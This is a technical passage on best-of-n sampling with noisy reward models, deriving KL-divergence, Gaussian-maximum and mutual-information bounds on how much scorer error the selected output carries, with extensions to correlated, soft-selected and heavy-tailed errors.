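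The formula can far exceed the divergence on a factual question. If a model answers in the same words nine times out of ten and that answer also scores highest, the divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats, while the formula gives 2.05 at n = 20. The experiment provides little evidence of how common such prompts are, because Beirami and colleagues chose the four prompts by hand and a reward for high probability favours texts that are likely to repeat.

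A newer estimate uses only the scores, so it also accounts for ties between different texts. It comes from a result about a variant of best-of-n, introduced in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), that selects one draw with probability proportional to e^(β × score) instead of always selecting the top scorer. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that the divergence of this variant is at most log n minus the entropy of the n selection probabilities, averaged over sets of draws. As β grows, the variant approaches ordinary best-of-n with random tie-breaking. If m draws tie for the top score, the selection probability of each approaches 1/m, and the upper limit becomes the average of log(n/m).

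For two equally likely outputs and n = 16, this bound is 0.73 nats, just above the true divergence of 0.69. If ties never occur, m is always 1 and the bound is log n, which is larger than KL_n, so it makes sense to calculate both and use the smaller.

### Using the formula in practice

The formula log n − (n−1)/n is close to exact for long, varied answers with finely graded scores and n in the tens or hundreds. It is a poor estimate of the divergence for short factual answers, for pass/fail scores, and whenever n is large enough that the winning text or score usually appears several times among the draws. Length alone is an unreliable guide, since a 100-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.99 still has a probability of 37%. Counting how many of the n draws share the top score is a better check and requires no extra samples.

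Published comparisons that plot reward against the formula can overstate the divergence of best-of-n but not understate it. As Beirami and colleagues point out, the true trade-off between reward and divergence is therefore at least as good as the plots show. The divergence averaged over many prompts is also at most KL_n, and how far below it falls depends on the share of prompts with short or predictable answers.

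The limit also applies to procedures that select repeatedly within one output. If the model draws n candidates for each successive block of text and keeps one before continuing, Beirami and colleagues show that the total divergence is at most KL_n times the expected number of blocks. An agent that chooses among four candidate actions at each of 30 turns could diverge by up to about 19 nats. The actual divergence may be much lower, though, because the same short action is often drawn more than once.

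A smaller divergence gives a tighter limit on the winner's error when the error is fixed for each text, but not necessarily when it is drawn fresh for each sample. Copies of a text share the same fixed error, so choosing between them cannot inflate it. The true divergence of the text, which may be well below KL_n, therefore limits the winner's error. For fresh error, the limit depends on the joint divergence of the text and its error. With continuous noise, this can be as large as KL_n even when every draw reads "Paris".

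## The Gaussian maximum and the information bound

When all n outputs are equally good, the errors alone decide which one ranks first, and the winner's error is the largest of the n. If the errors are also independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the winner's average error is

σ·M_n,

where M_n is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. For n = 16, M_n is about 1.77. A reward model whose errors have a standard deviation of one point would then overrate the winner by 1.77 points on average. The whole gain in score would be error, because all sixteen answers are equally good.

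With independent normal errors, the winner's average error is largest when all n outputs have the same true reward. The winner's error is one of the n errors, so it never exceeds the largest of them, whatever the true rewards are. Differences in true reward can only lower the average, because the winner is then sometimes not the output with the largest error.

### The expected maximum of n normal variables

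The winner's quantile has the density n·u^(n−1), as before. Converting quantiles into normal values gives

M_n = n · ∫ x·φ(x)·Φ(x)^(n−1) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density, Φ is its distribution function and the integral runs over all real numbers. For two draws the result is 1/√π ≈ 0.564. For five it is already awkward: *A Short Note on the Average Maximal Number of Balls in a Bin* (2019) gives 5·arccos(−23/27)/(2π^(3/2)), about 1.163, and adds that there appears to be no known closed form for general n.

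*Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) uses numerical integration, in a few lines of Python, to find the expected range, which is the average distance between the largest and smallest of n values. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the expected range is 2·M_n. Its values of 1.128 for n = 2 and 5.015 for n = 100 therefore give M_n ≈ 0.564 and 2.508. The article also gives an approximation that any spreadsheet can evaluate, in which M_n is roughly the normal quantile at (n − 0.375)/(n + 0.25). For n = 16 this gives 1.769, compared with the exact value of 1.766 in the lookup table of *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*.

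That table ends at n = 200. For larger samples, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* fits the formula (0.2069·log log n + 0.942)^4, intended for n from 2 to 100 million. The formula gives 3.24 at n = 1,000. M_n grows slowly, and its growth slows further as n increases. Going from 16 to 32 draws adds 0.30, and going from 100 to 200 adds 0.24.

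The winner's error also varies less from run to run than an ordinary sample's error. A companion formula gives the maximum a standard deviation of 0.54σ at n = 16, so the winner's error typically lies between about 1.2σ and 2.3σ. It is negative only if all sixteen errors are negative, which happens on average once in 65,536 runs.

### A limit from the number of draws alone

M_n is at most √(2 log n). The short proof here follows the lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) by Rigollet and Hütter. Let X₁, …, X_n be the n standard normal variables, X their maximum, and s any positive number.

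1. The product s·M_n is the average of log(e^(sX)). The logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence s·M_n is at most the logarithm of the average of e^(sX).
2. The number e^(sX) is one of the n positive numbers e^(sX₁), …, e^(sX_n), so it is at most their sum.
3. For a standard normal variable, the average of e^(sX_i) is e^(s²/2). The sum therefore averages n·e^(s²/2).
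4. Taking the logarithm and dividing by s gives M_n ≤ (log n)/s + s/2.
5. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log n), where its two terms are equal. This gives M_n ≤ √(2 log n).

For n = 16 the limit is 2.35, a third more than the true value of 1.77. Step 1 adds 0.44 of the excess, and replacing the maximum with a sum in step 2 adds the other 0.15. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* calls the limit "hopelessly inaccurate" in small samples.

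Only step 3 of the argument uses the normal distribution, and a sub-Gaussian error with parameter σ satisfies that step as an inequality, by definition. No step assumes that the errors are independent. The winner's average error is therefore at most σ√(2 log n) for any sub-Gaussian errors with parameter σ, even if the errors of different draws are correlated.

The limit applies to the average over many runs, and single runs can exceed it. With sixteen independent normal errors, the largest exceeds the 2.35σ limit in about 14% of runs. For single runs, *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives an upper limit of n·e^(−t²/(2σ²)) on the chance that any of n errors exceeds t. At n = 16 and t = 4σ, this upper limit is 0.54%, while the actual chance for normal errors is 0.05%.

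### How slowly the excess disappears

The ratio of M_n to √(2 log n) approaches 1 as n grows, so the bound grows at the right rate. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) use M_n in a simplified model of best-of-n with normally distributed rewards, and place it between √(2 log n) − o(1) and √(2 log n), where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n increases. The gap between M_n and √(2 log n) shrinks slowly, from 0.59 at n = 16 to 0.48 at n = 1,000.

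The main part of the difference has a simple form:

−(log log n + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n)).

At n = 16 this correction is −0.75, which lowers the limit from 2.35 to 1.60. Yano and colleagues centre the distribution of the maximum on the corrected value in their analysis of best-of-n. This value is not quite the mean, because the centred and rescaled maximum of n normal variables approaches a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed and has a mean of about 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant). *Alpha-divergence Variational Inference Meets Importance Weighted Auto-Encoders* (2022) therefore includes a further term, +0.577/√(2 log n), in its expansion of the mean. At n = 16 this term raises the estimate from 1.60, which is 0.17 below the true mean, to 1.85, which is 0.08 above it.

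The numerator of the correction grows like log log n and the denominator like √(log n), so their ratio falls slowly. The correction shrinks only from 0.75 at n = 16 to 0.60 at n = 1,000, and halving its n = 16 value takes about 45 trillion draws. *On the norming constants for normal maxima* (2013) adds one more term to the expansion of a centring constant. That term is about 0.06 at n = 16, and the remaining error is of order (log log n)²/(log n)^(5/2). Every term shrinks with a power of log n instead of a power of n, so the asymptotic formula is a poor approximation at the sample sizes people use.

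M_n is still below √(2 log n) at ten billion draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* reports a value of 6.45 from a statistics package for n = 10^10, while √(2 log n) is 6.79. For n in the tens or hundreds, it is better to look M_n up than to approximate it by √(2 log n).

### How much error a given divergence allows

The proof of the √(2 log n) bound uses only one fact about the selection, the number of draws. We can get a sharper bound from the divergence between the best-of-n policy and the base policy, but this requires a way to relate the divergence between two distributions to the difference between their means.

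Take an old and a new distribution over outputs, and any function h of the output. Let Z be the average of e^h under the old distribution. Multiplying every old probability by e^h and dividing by Z gives a third distribution, the *tilted* distribution. The log ratio of new to old probability is h − log Z plus the log ratio of new to tilted probability. Averaging over outputs of the new distribution gives

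KL = (new average of h) − log Z + (divergence of the new distribution from the tilted one).

Divergences are never negative, so dropping the last one leaves

new average of h ≤ KL + log Z.

This inequality is the useful half of Donsker and Varadhan's variational formula for KL divergence. The other half is that a suitable h brings the two sides arbitrarily close.

Now let the old distribution be the base policy, and suppose that the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ:

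1. Choose h = λ × error for some positive λ. By the definition of sub-Gaussian, Z is at most e^(λ²σ²/2).
2. The inequality becomes λ × (new average error) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by λ gives: new average error ≤ KL/λ + λσ²/2.
4. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

new average error ≤ σ√(2·KL).

Step 3 has the same form as step 4 of the earlier proof, with the KL divergence in place of log n. Replacing λ with −λ shows that the average error is at least −σ√(2·KL).

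Mroueh proves this inequality for the reward and uses it to bound how much any policy can raise the average reward. The inequality holds for every function of the output with sub-Gaussian tails, so it also applies to the error. It doesn't depend on how the new policy was produced. Reinforcement learning that moves a model 10 nats from the base policy could add up to 4.47σ of error on average, while best-of-16, whose divergence is at most 1.84 nats, can add at most 1.92σ.

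The square root also follows from the inequality. A small divergence permits a comparatively large change in the average. At 0.02 nats the average can shift by up to 0.2σ, and at 2 nats by up to 2σ, so increasing the divergence a hundredfold increases the permitted shift only tenfold.

### The bound from mutual information

Russo and Zou reach a similar limit from the other side, through the information that the choice carries. Let I be the mutual information between the index of the winner and the n errors. Their result is

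|average error of the winner| ≤ σ√(2·I).

The proof applies the previous inequality separately to each position among the draws:

1. Learning that draw i won changes the distribution of all n errors. The mutual information I is the divergence between the changed and the original distribution, averaged over the possible winners.
2. Ignoring the other n − 1 errors cannot increase a divergence, by the data-processing inequality. The divergence for error i alone is therefore no larger.
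3. By the sub-Gaussian inequality, the squared average of error i, given that draw i won, is at most 2σ² times the divergence for error i alone.
4. Averaging over i shows that these squared averages have a mean of at most 2σ²·I. The square of a mean never exceeds the mean of the squares, and taking the square root gives the result.

In best-of-n, the index of the selected output carries at most log n nats, which again gives the limit σ√(2 log n). The limit is lower when the choice carries less information. For example, choosing at random from the top four of sixteen equally good outputs carries log 4 nats, so the limit is 1.67σ, while the true average error is 1.20σ for independent normal errors. For the four answers with coin-flip errors in the first section, the choice carried 1.10 nats, so the limit is 1.48 points, and the winner's average error was 0.875 points.

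Step 2 can loosen the bound a great deal. Russo and Zou describe a rule that reads the value in position 1 and uses it only to decide which of the other positions to report. With sixteen independent errors, the choice can carry log 15 ≈ 2.71 nats of information about the errors, so the bound permits a bias of 2.33σ. The actual bias is zero because the reported error had no influence on the choice. For such cases, they suggest examining the divergence of the reported value directly.

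For best-of-n with equally good outputs and independent, continuous errors, that divergence is exactly KL_n. Step 2 discards the (n−1)/n nats of information about the losing draws.

The index bound also applies when the candidates don't come from a single base policy. If a coding tool picks among the results of four different models, the choice carries at most log 4 nats of information, so the winner's average error is at most 1.67σ, provided each model's errors are measured relative to that model's own average. If some models' outputs are harder to score, Russo and Zou replace σ² with the average σ² of the selected model.

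They also show a lower bound on the winner's mean squared error. For independent normal errors with σ = 1 and any fixed true rewards, this error is at least one eighth of the entropy of the winner's index, minus a constant smaller than 2.5. When the outputs are equally good, the bound is sure to be positive only above 20 nats, or about 485 million draws. Their upper bound on the mean squared error is also loose. At n = 16 it is about 29σ², while the true value for equally good outputs is 3.4σ².

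### Fixed error and fresh error

A fixed error is a function of the text, so the sub-Gaussian inequality applies directly. The base policy is the old distribution, the best-of-n policy is the new one, and the divergence between them is at most KL_n. Therefore

average error of the winner ≤ σ√(2·KL_n), where KL_n = log n − (n−1)/n.

Mroueh states the corresponding result for the average reward and describes it as a refinement of the classical √(2 log n) limit. True rewards may vary in any way across answers, and the error may depend on them. The limit holds whether the reward model overrates bad answers or good ones, as long as its centred errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ under the base policy.

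Repeated texts lower the limit further. In the earlier example of a model that gives the same top-scoring answer nine times out of ten, the divergence is at most 0.11 nats, so the winner's average error is at most 0.46σ for any number of draws. The formula with n = 20 gives a limit of 2.02σ.

The same argument works for fresh error if each draw is treated as a pair, made up of the text the model writes and the error the scorer adds. If the scorer's random errors are independent from draw to draw, the n pairs are independent samples from a single distribution. The score is the text's true reward plus the error, so it is a function of the pair, and choosing the highest score is ordinary best-of-n among pairs.

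The divergence of the selected pair from an ordinary pair is therefore at most KL_n. The error is a function of the pair, so the same limit of σ√(2·KL_n) follows. The limit also covers an error that is partly fixed and partly fresh, because the pair contains the total error. If the scorer's random errors are correlated across draws, the pairs are not independent and this argument fails, but the σ√(2 log n) limit still holds.

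In the earlier case where every draw reads "Paris", the winning score among 20 draws with independent normal noise is 1.87σ too high on average. This does no harm if the score only ranks the answers, but it misleads anyone who reads the winning score as an estimate of quality.

Both kinds of limit are proportional to σ, so a more accurate scorer lowers both. In the earlier example with a fixed part of 0.6 and a fresh part of 0.8, averaging sixteen scorings reduced σ from 1 to about 0.63. For best-of-16, this lowers the limit from 1.92 to 1.21 points. With a single scoring per output, getting below 1.21 would require reducing the number of samples to four.

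The limit also applies to averages across prompts. If the errors on every prompt are centred and sub-Gaussian with the same σ, the average error over all prompts is at most σ√(2 × average divergence), because the square root is concave.

### Comparing the three quantities

The table gives the exact average error for equally good outputs with independent normal errors, followed by the two limits, all in units of σ.

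| n | Exact average (M_n) | Limit from divergence, √(2·KL_n) | Limit from the index, √(2 log n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.67 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.64 | 6.79 |

At small n, the limit from the divergence is much closer to the true value than the limit from the index. With two draws, the divergence limit is 10% too high, while the index limit is more than twice the true value. At n = 16, they are 8% and 33% too high, respectively. The gap between the two limits shrinks as n grows.

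When the errors are normal and independent across draws, σ·M_n is the better limit, since it is smaller than both others and the average error cannot exceed it, whatever the true rewards are. The argument for it requires the errors to be exactly normal. The limit from the divergence is 8% larger at n = 16, but it holds for every sub-Gaussian error with the same σ.

### Where the remaining gap comes from

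At n = 16, best-of-n has a divergence of 1.84 nats, which allows an average error of up to 1.92σ, but the actual average is 1.77σ. The difference arises because the inequality drops one term from the identity behind the variational formula, the divergence of the new distribution from the tilted one. Equality therefore requires the new distribution to be the tilted distribution, which multiplies each original probability by a factor proportional to e^(λ × error).

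Tilting a normal density, by multiplying it by e^(λx) and rescaling, gives a normal density with the same standard deviation and a higher mean. Shifting the whole distribution without changing its shape therefore raises the average of a normal error with the least KL divergence from the original distribution. A shift of δ standard deviations gives a divergence of δ²/2 nats.

A pure shift of 1.77σ would produce a divergence of only 1.56 nats. Best-of-16 produces 1.84, and the other 0.28 nats are the divergence of the winner's error from a normal error with mean 1.77σ and standard deviation σ. Most of this difference comes from the narrower distribution of the winner's error, which has a standard deviation of only 0.54σ. A normal distribution that narrow diverges by about 0.26 nats from one with standard deviation σ and the same mean. The remaining 0.02 nats come from the distribution's shape,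 which has a longer right tail.

No rule for choosing one of sixteen draws could produce the pure shift, because no rule can make an outcome more than sixteen times as likely. A shift of 1.77σ would make an error of 3.5σ about 100 times as likely. The required factor exceeds 16 for every error above 2.45σ, which includes about a quarter of the shifted distribution. Best-of-n returns fewer of these large errors than the shift would, and reaches the same average by almost never returning a low one.

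Mroueh also derives limits that take the spread of the selected values into account. They use Rényi divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence and whose members differ in how much weight they give to large probability ratios. These limits do not help for sixteen normal errors, even though the winner's error varies much less than an ordinary error. None of them is below 1.92σ, even when the sub-Gaussian parameter of the winner's error is set to that error's variance, the smallest value that could be valid.

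The part of best-of-n's divergence that does not raise the average grows from 0.03 nats at n = 2 to 0.28 at n = 16 and 0.66 at n = 1,000. For large n it grows roughly as half of log log n. But the effect of each additional nat on the average shrinks as the shift grows, since at a shift of δ standard deviations one more nat moves the average by about 1/δ. These two effects nearly cancel, and the gap between M_n and √(2·KL_n) is 0.15 at n = 16, 0.20 at n = 1,000 and 0.19 at n = ten billion.

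## Why the winner usually carries less noise than the bound allows

With independent normal errors, the output selected from sixteen carries the full 1.77σ of error only when all sixteen are equally good and the rule always picks the highest score. Differences in quality, errors shared between outputs, and randomness in the choice all lower this figure. Some of them also reduce the selected output's true reward.

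### True differences between the outputs

Suppose that the true rewards of base-policy samples are normal with standard deviation τ, and that the errors are normal with standard deviation σ and independent of the true rewards. The proxy reward then has standard deviation √(τ² + σ²), so the winner's score exceeds the base-policy average by √(τ² + σ²)·M_n on average. Three steps show how much of this gain is real:

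1. Measure true reward and score from their base-policy averages, and subtract from the true reward a fraction a = τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the score. The remainder is uncorrelated with the score.
2. Jointly normal variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. A sample with score s therefore has an average true reward of a·s and an average error of (1 − a)·s.
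3. Best-of-n selects on the scores alone, so the same proportions hold for the winner:

gain in true reward = τ²·M_n / √(τ² + σ²)

average error = σ²·M_n / √(τ² + σ²).

The gain in score thus divides in proportion to the two variances. With τ = σ = 1 and n = 16, the winner's score is 2.50 points above average, of which 1.25 points are true reward and 1.25 are error. The limits from the divergence and from the index are 1.92 and 2.35. Other values of τ, with σ = 1 and n = 16, give:

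| Spread of true rewards (τ) | Gain in true reward | Average error of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 5.03 | 0.56 |

Yu and colleagues prove that, in their Gaussian model, no selection rule can gain more than τ·M_n in true reward. With τ = σ = 1, selecting by the noisy score achieves 71% of that maximum. Six samples with an error-free scorer would then give as much gain as sixteen with the noisy one.

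Gao and colleagues give the formula in step 2 as a model of *regressional Goodhart*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional version, selecting for a high score also selects for favourable noise, so the true reward is lower than the score predicts. Their proof requires true rewards to be normally distributed. The formula is exact if the errors are also normal, and approximate for other errors that stay within a narrow enough range.

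The formula also shows how to correct the winning score. If τ = σ, halving the winner's distance from the average score gives an estimate of its true reward that is right on average. The correction doesn't change which output wins.

Under these assumptions, the average true reward never falls as n grows, because it is a positive multiple of M_n. When τ = σ = 1, going from 16 to 32 samples adds 0.21 points of true reward and 0.21 points of error. The gap between score and true reward can therefore grow even while the selected outputs improve. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward did eventually fall, so they conclude that either the noise violated the assumptions or something other than regressional Goodhart was involved.

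Errors that depend on the true reward change how the winner's score divides between true reward and error. If true and proxy reward are jointly normal, the winner's gain in true reward is M_n times their covariance, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward. This gain rises with n whenever the two are positively correlated. For example, a reward model that halves every difference in reward still ranks every output correctly, so with τ = 1 the best of sixteen gains the full 1.77 points of true reward. The winner's proxy score rises by only 0.88, so its average error is −0.88.

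### A tighter limit from the noisy score

The divergence limit of 1.92σ covers the case where the whole shift in distribution affects the error. When the true rewards vary, the score is only a noisy indication of the error, and part of the shift affects the true reward instead.

While the ordinary data-processing inequality only rules out an increase in divergence, a *strong* data-processing inequality puts a number on how much the divergence must shrink. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) surveys such results. For a normal input and a map that adds independent normal noise, *Linear Bounds between Contraction Coefficients for f-Divergences* (2015) proves that the remaining fraction is at most

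input variance / (input variance + noise variance),

which is the squared correlation between input and output.

Here the input is the score and the output is the error. For a given score, the error is a fixed multiple of the score plus independent normal noise, and this relation is the same for the winner as for any other sample. The squared correlation between score and error is σ²/(τ² + σ²). The winner's score has a divergence of KL_n from an ordinary score, so the winner's error has a divergence of at most KL_n·σ²/(τ² + σ²), and

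average error ≤ σ·√(2·KL_n·σ²/(τ² + σ²)).

With τ = σ = 1 and n = 16, half of the 1.84 nats remain, and the limit falls from 1.92 to 1.35. The exact value is 1.25, so the limit is 8% too high, as it was for equally good outputs.

The same number for the average error can be derived more simply. The divergence limit applied to the score, whose standard deviation is √2, allows a gain of 2.71 points, and half of that gain is error. The strong inequality restricts the whole distribution of the winner's error, so it also limits, for example, how often that error can exceed a given threshold.

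A version for mutual information tightens the index limit. The errors contain at most a fixed fraction of the information that the scores contain about the winner's index, and this fraction is the same for n independent pairs as for one. *On Maximal Correlation, Hypercontractivity, and the Data Processing Inequality* (Anantharam, Gohari and colleagues, 2013) proves this for variables with finitely many values, and *Linear Bounds* points to a proof for general variables. With τ = σ = 1, the sixteen errors contain at most half of log 16 in information about the index, so the limit drops from 2.35 to 1.67.

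The squared correlation is the right fraction for normal variables but not in general. Anantharam and colleagues refute an earlier claim by Erkip and Cover that the squared *maximal correlation*, the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the two variables, is always large enough. In their counterexample, a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 passes through a channel that sometimes erases it. The squared maximal correlation is 0.6, but the correct fraction is about 0.63. For rewards or errors that aren't normal, a limit calculated from the squared correlation can therefore be too low.

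### One clearly better candidate

Russo and Zou simulated a case in which one candidate stands out, whereas normally distributed true rewards spread the outputs smoothly. Of 1,000 candidates, 999 had a true value of zero and one had a true value between 1 and 4. Each observed value included independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, and the rule selected the candidate with the highest observed value. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the entropy of the choice, the bound calculated from that entropy and the actual bias all fell as the better candidate's true value increased.

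At one end of the range, no candidate has an advantage, so the entropy is log 1,000 ≈ 6.91 nats, the limit is 3.72 and the bias is 3.24. At the other end, the better candidate has an advantage of 4 and wins about 76% of the time. The entropy falls to about 2.2 nats, the limit to about 2.1 and the bias to about 1.1. Russo and Zou found that least angle regression, a method that adds variables to a statistical model one at a time, also had less bias when the data contained a stronger signal.

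In their simulation the better candidate has a fixed position, but in best-of-n it can be in any position, so the winner's index still has entropy log n. The argument still applies to each set of n outputs separately, with their true rewards held fixed. If one of sixteen answers is better than the rest by 4σ, it nearly always wins, and the winner's error averages about 0.1σ, while the bound is about 0.6σ. The bound is loose here because it depends on the square root of the information, which shrinks more slowly than the information itself.

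### Errors that the candidates share

To see what happens when the candidates share part of their error, split each error into a common part, which doesn't affect the choice, and an individual part:

error of draw i = σ·(√ρ·W + √(1−ρ)·Y_i),

where W and the Y_i are independent standard normal variables. Each error still has standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ. *Comparison Inequalities for Order Statistics of Gaussian Arrays* (2015) uses the same construction to compare correlated Gaussian processes. The common part W averages zero whichever draw wins, so for equally good outputs the winner's average error is

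σ·√(1−ρ)·M_n.

At n = 16 this is 1.25σ for ρ = 0.5 and 0.56σ for ρ = 0.9.

Whether σ needs this correction depends on how it was measured. If a developer compares proxy and true reward on a test set with one answer for each of many prompts, the spread of the errors includes any tendency of the reward model to overrate all answers to some prompts and underrate all answers to others. All sixteen candidates for a prompt share that part of the error, and the factor √(1−ρ) removes it. If σ was instead measured across samples for a single prompt, with the error centred for that prompt, it already excludes the shared part, and applying the factor would count the reduction twice.

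The answers can also share an error that changes from run to run. For example, a judge model that grades all sixteen answers in one pass may score them all too high in that run. The errors are then correlated even though the texts are independent.

When the true rewards differ, selection improves if the outputs share part of their error. With τ = σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, only half of the error variance affects which output is selected. The winner's average gain in true reward then rises from 1.25 to 1.44 points, and its average error falls from 1.25 to 0.72.

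Errors can also be negatively correlated. A judge that must divide a fixed total of points among sixteen answers must underrate others if it overrates one. If the errors sum to zero and are otherwise interchangeable, ρ is −1/15. The formula then gives 1.82σ, which is slightly more than for independent errors but still below the index limit.

Repeated texts are an extreme case of shared error. If each text has a fixed error, all copies of it count as one candidate. If sixteen draws contain only four different texts, and these behave like four independent samples, the winner's average error is M_4 = 1.03σ instead of 1.77σ. For a model with ten equally likely outputs, sixteen draws contain 8.1 different texts on average, and the winner's average error is about 1.43σ if the ten errors are independent and normal. Repetition doesn't reduce the winner's average error if each copy gets a fresh error.

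Repetition reduces the chances of finding a better answer, whereas a common offset leaves the true differences between the candidates unchanged. With τ = σ = 1, four different texts yield 0.73 points of true reward, compared with 1.25 for sixteen.

### Choosing at random among the top scorers

A rule that doesn't always keep the highest scorer depends less on the errors. For a random pick among the top m of n outputs, Russo and Zou's limit is

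σ·√(2·log(n/m)).

For the top four of sixteen, this is the 1.67σ calculated earlier.

Russo and Zou also show that the limit becomes tight as n/m grows. If the n outputs are divided at random into m equal groups, the top scorers from each group cannot average more than the top m outputs overall, so a random pick from the top m carries noise of at least σ·M_(n/m). For sixteen outputs and m = 4, this floor is 1.03σ. The ratio of the floor to the limit approaches 1 as n/m increases.

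Randomizing the choice also lowers true reward. In the model with independent normal true rewards and errors, every rule that uses only the scores increases true reward and error in the ratio τ² to σ². When τ = σ = 1, picking at random from the top four of sixteen outputs, instead of taking the top one, reduces both from 1.25 to 0.85. Ordinary best-of-5 gives 0.82 of each with less than a third of the samples, so randomizing has no advantage over drawing fewer outputs in this model.

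### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n selects each draw with probability proportional to e^(β × score), so the weights rise smoothly with the score instead of cutting off sharply at m. A tiny change in the scores barely changes these weights, even when it changes which draw scores highest. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) show that these weights maximize the expected score plus 1/β times the entropy of the choice. Russo and Zou also propose these weights, describing them as a form of regularization.

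For normal true rewards and errors, integration by parts gives the exact result:

average error = β·σ²·(1 − c), gain in true reward = β·τ²·(1 − c).

Here c is the average chance that two independent picks from the same n draws, made with these weights, select the same draw. Since c is positive, the error cannot exceed β·σ² however many samples are drawn, whereas under ordinary best-of-n it grows without limit. The gain in true reward is also capped. With β = τ = σ = 1, soft best-of-n can never gain more than 1 point of true reward, while ordinary best-of-n gains more than that with only 8 samples.

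Soft best-of-n can achieve a similar gain with less divergence from the base policy. As n grows, its distribution approaches the base policy tilted by e^(β × score), which has the highest average score of any policy with the same divergence. In the example with β = 1, the tilted policy gains exactly 1 point of true reward at a divergence of 1 nat. Best-of-8 needs 1.20 nats for almost the same gain.

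*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the tilted policy's divergence from soft best-of-n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that no faster rate is possible in general. For scores between 0 and 1, this divergence is at most ε nats if β ≤ log(1 + 4nε). With n = 16 and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, β can therefore be as high as 2.

That setting selects weakly. If the scores are quantiles, the tilted policy with β = 2 returns outputs at an average quantile of 0.66, compared with 0.94 for best-of-16. Its divergence is 0.15 nats, which limits the average error to 0.55σ. Soft best-of-16 with the same β selects slightly more weakly, so its average quantile is at most 0.66 and its average error at most 0.55σ.

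Aminian and colleagues give a simpler bound for the divergence of soft best-of-n with scores between 0 and 1:

KL ≤ log(n / (1 + (n−1)·e^(−β))).

At n = 16 and β = 2, this bound allows 1.66 nats, about eleven times the tilted policy's divergence. As β grows, the bound approaches log n, which is larger than the general limit KL_n. At n = 16, KL_n is the smaller of the two above β ≈ 2.3.

### When smoothing can raise true reward

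In the normal model, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so choosing any output other than the top scorer lowers the expected true reward. Smoothing can increase true reward only if the highest scores are less reliable than those slightly below them.

Aminian and colleagues describe this trade-off with an upper bound on the *regret*, which is how far the average true reward falls short of the best possible. They replace both rewards by their quantiles, which run from 0 to 1. One term of the bound depends on the reward model's errors. For small β it depends on roughly their mean square, and for ordinary best-of-n on the largest error of any output. Smoothing adds another term, log(C)/β, where 1/C is the base policy's probability of producing a truly best output. If that probability is 1%, this term is 0.58 at β = 8 and 0.07 at β = 64. Smoothing lowers the bound when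 it reduces the error term by more than log(C)/β. However, a smaller upper bound on regret doesn't establish that a policy has the higher true reward.

They also tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model with prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Harmlessness scores from a separate language model served as the true reward. With a weak reward model, harmlessness declined at large n under ordinary best-of-n, and soft selection reduced the decline. Both effects were small, since scores stayed roughly between 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale.

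Russo and Zou's simulation shows more clearly that randomizing the selection can make it less accurate. They mixed 1,000 candidates that had a positive true value with 100,000 whose true value was zero, then selected 100, either by taking the top scores or by randomized selection with β = 2. When the positive value was at least four times the noise's standard deviation, both methods picked almost only positive-value candidates, and randomized selection had much less bias. When it was one standard deviation, both picked mostly zero-value candidates. In between, randomized selection still had less bias but picked fewer positive-value candidates than taking the top 100.

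Results from robotics are similarly mixed. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies soft selection to 75 candidate actions scored for safety and task success. No single β was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

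## Noise with heavier tails, where the Gaussian formula fails

The limits σ√(2 log n) and σ√(2·KL_n) hold only for sub-Gaussian errors, where σ is the sub-Gaussian parameter. People usually measure the standard deviation instead. The two are equal for normal errors, but with heavier tails the selected output's average error can exceed both formulas.

### Exponential errors

Take an exponential variable with mean 1 and subtract 1. The result averages zero and has standard deviation 1, but large values are far more common than under a normal distribution. It exceeds 5 with probability 0.25%, compared with about one in 3.5 million for a standard normal variable. The light bulb argument gives the average of the largest of n such variables, so for equally good outputs the winner's average error is

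σ·(H_n − 1).

At n = 16 this is 2.38σ, just above the index limit of 2.35σ. Sixteen is the smallest n at which the index limit fails, and the tighter divergence limit already fails at n = 5. With 1,000 draws the winner's average error is 6.49σ, while the index limit, σ√(2 log n), is 3.72σ. Since H_n grows like log n, the ratio of the average error to the index limit increases without bound.

The earlier proofs fail at the step that bounds the average of e^(λ × error). For this error, the average is e^(−λ)/(1−λ) when λ is below 1 and infinite when λ is 1 or more, so no sub-Gaussian parameter, however large, satisfies the definition.

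A weaker condition rescues the argument. An error is *sub-gamma* with parameters σ and c if the average of e^(λ × error) is at most

e^(λ²σ² / (2(1 − cλ)))

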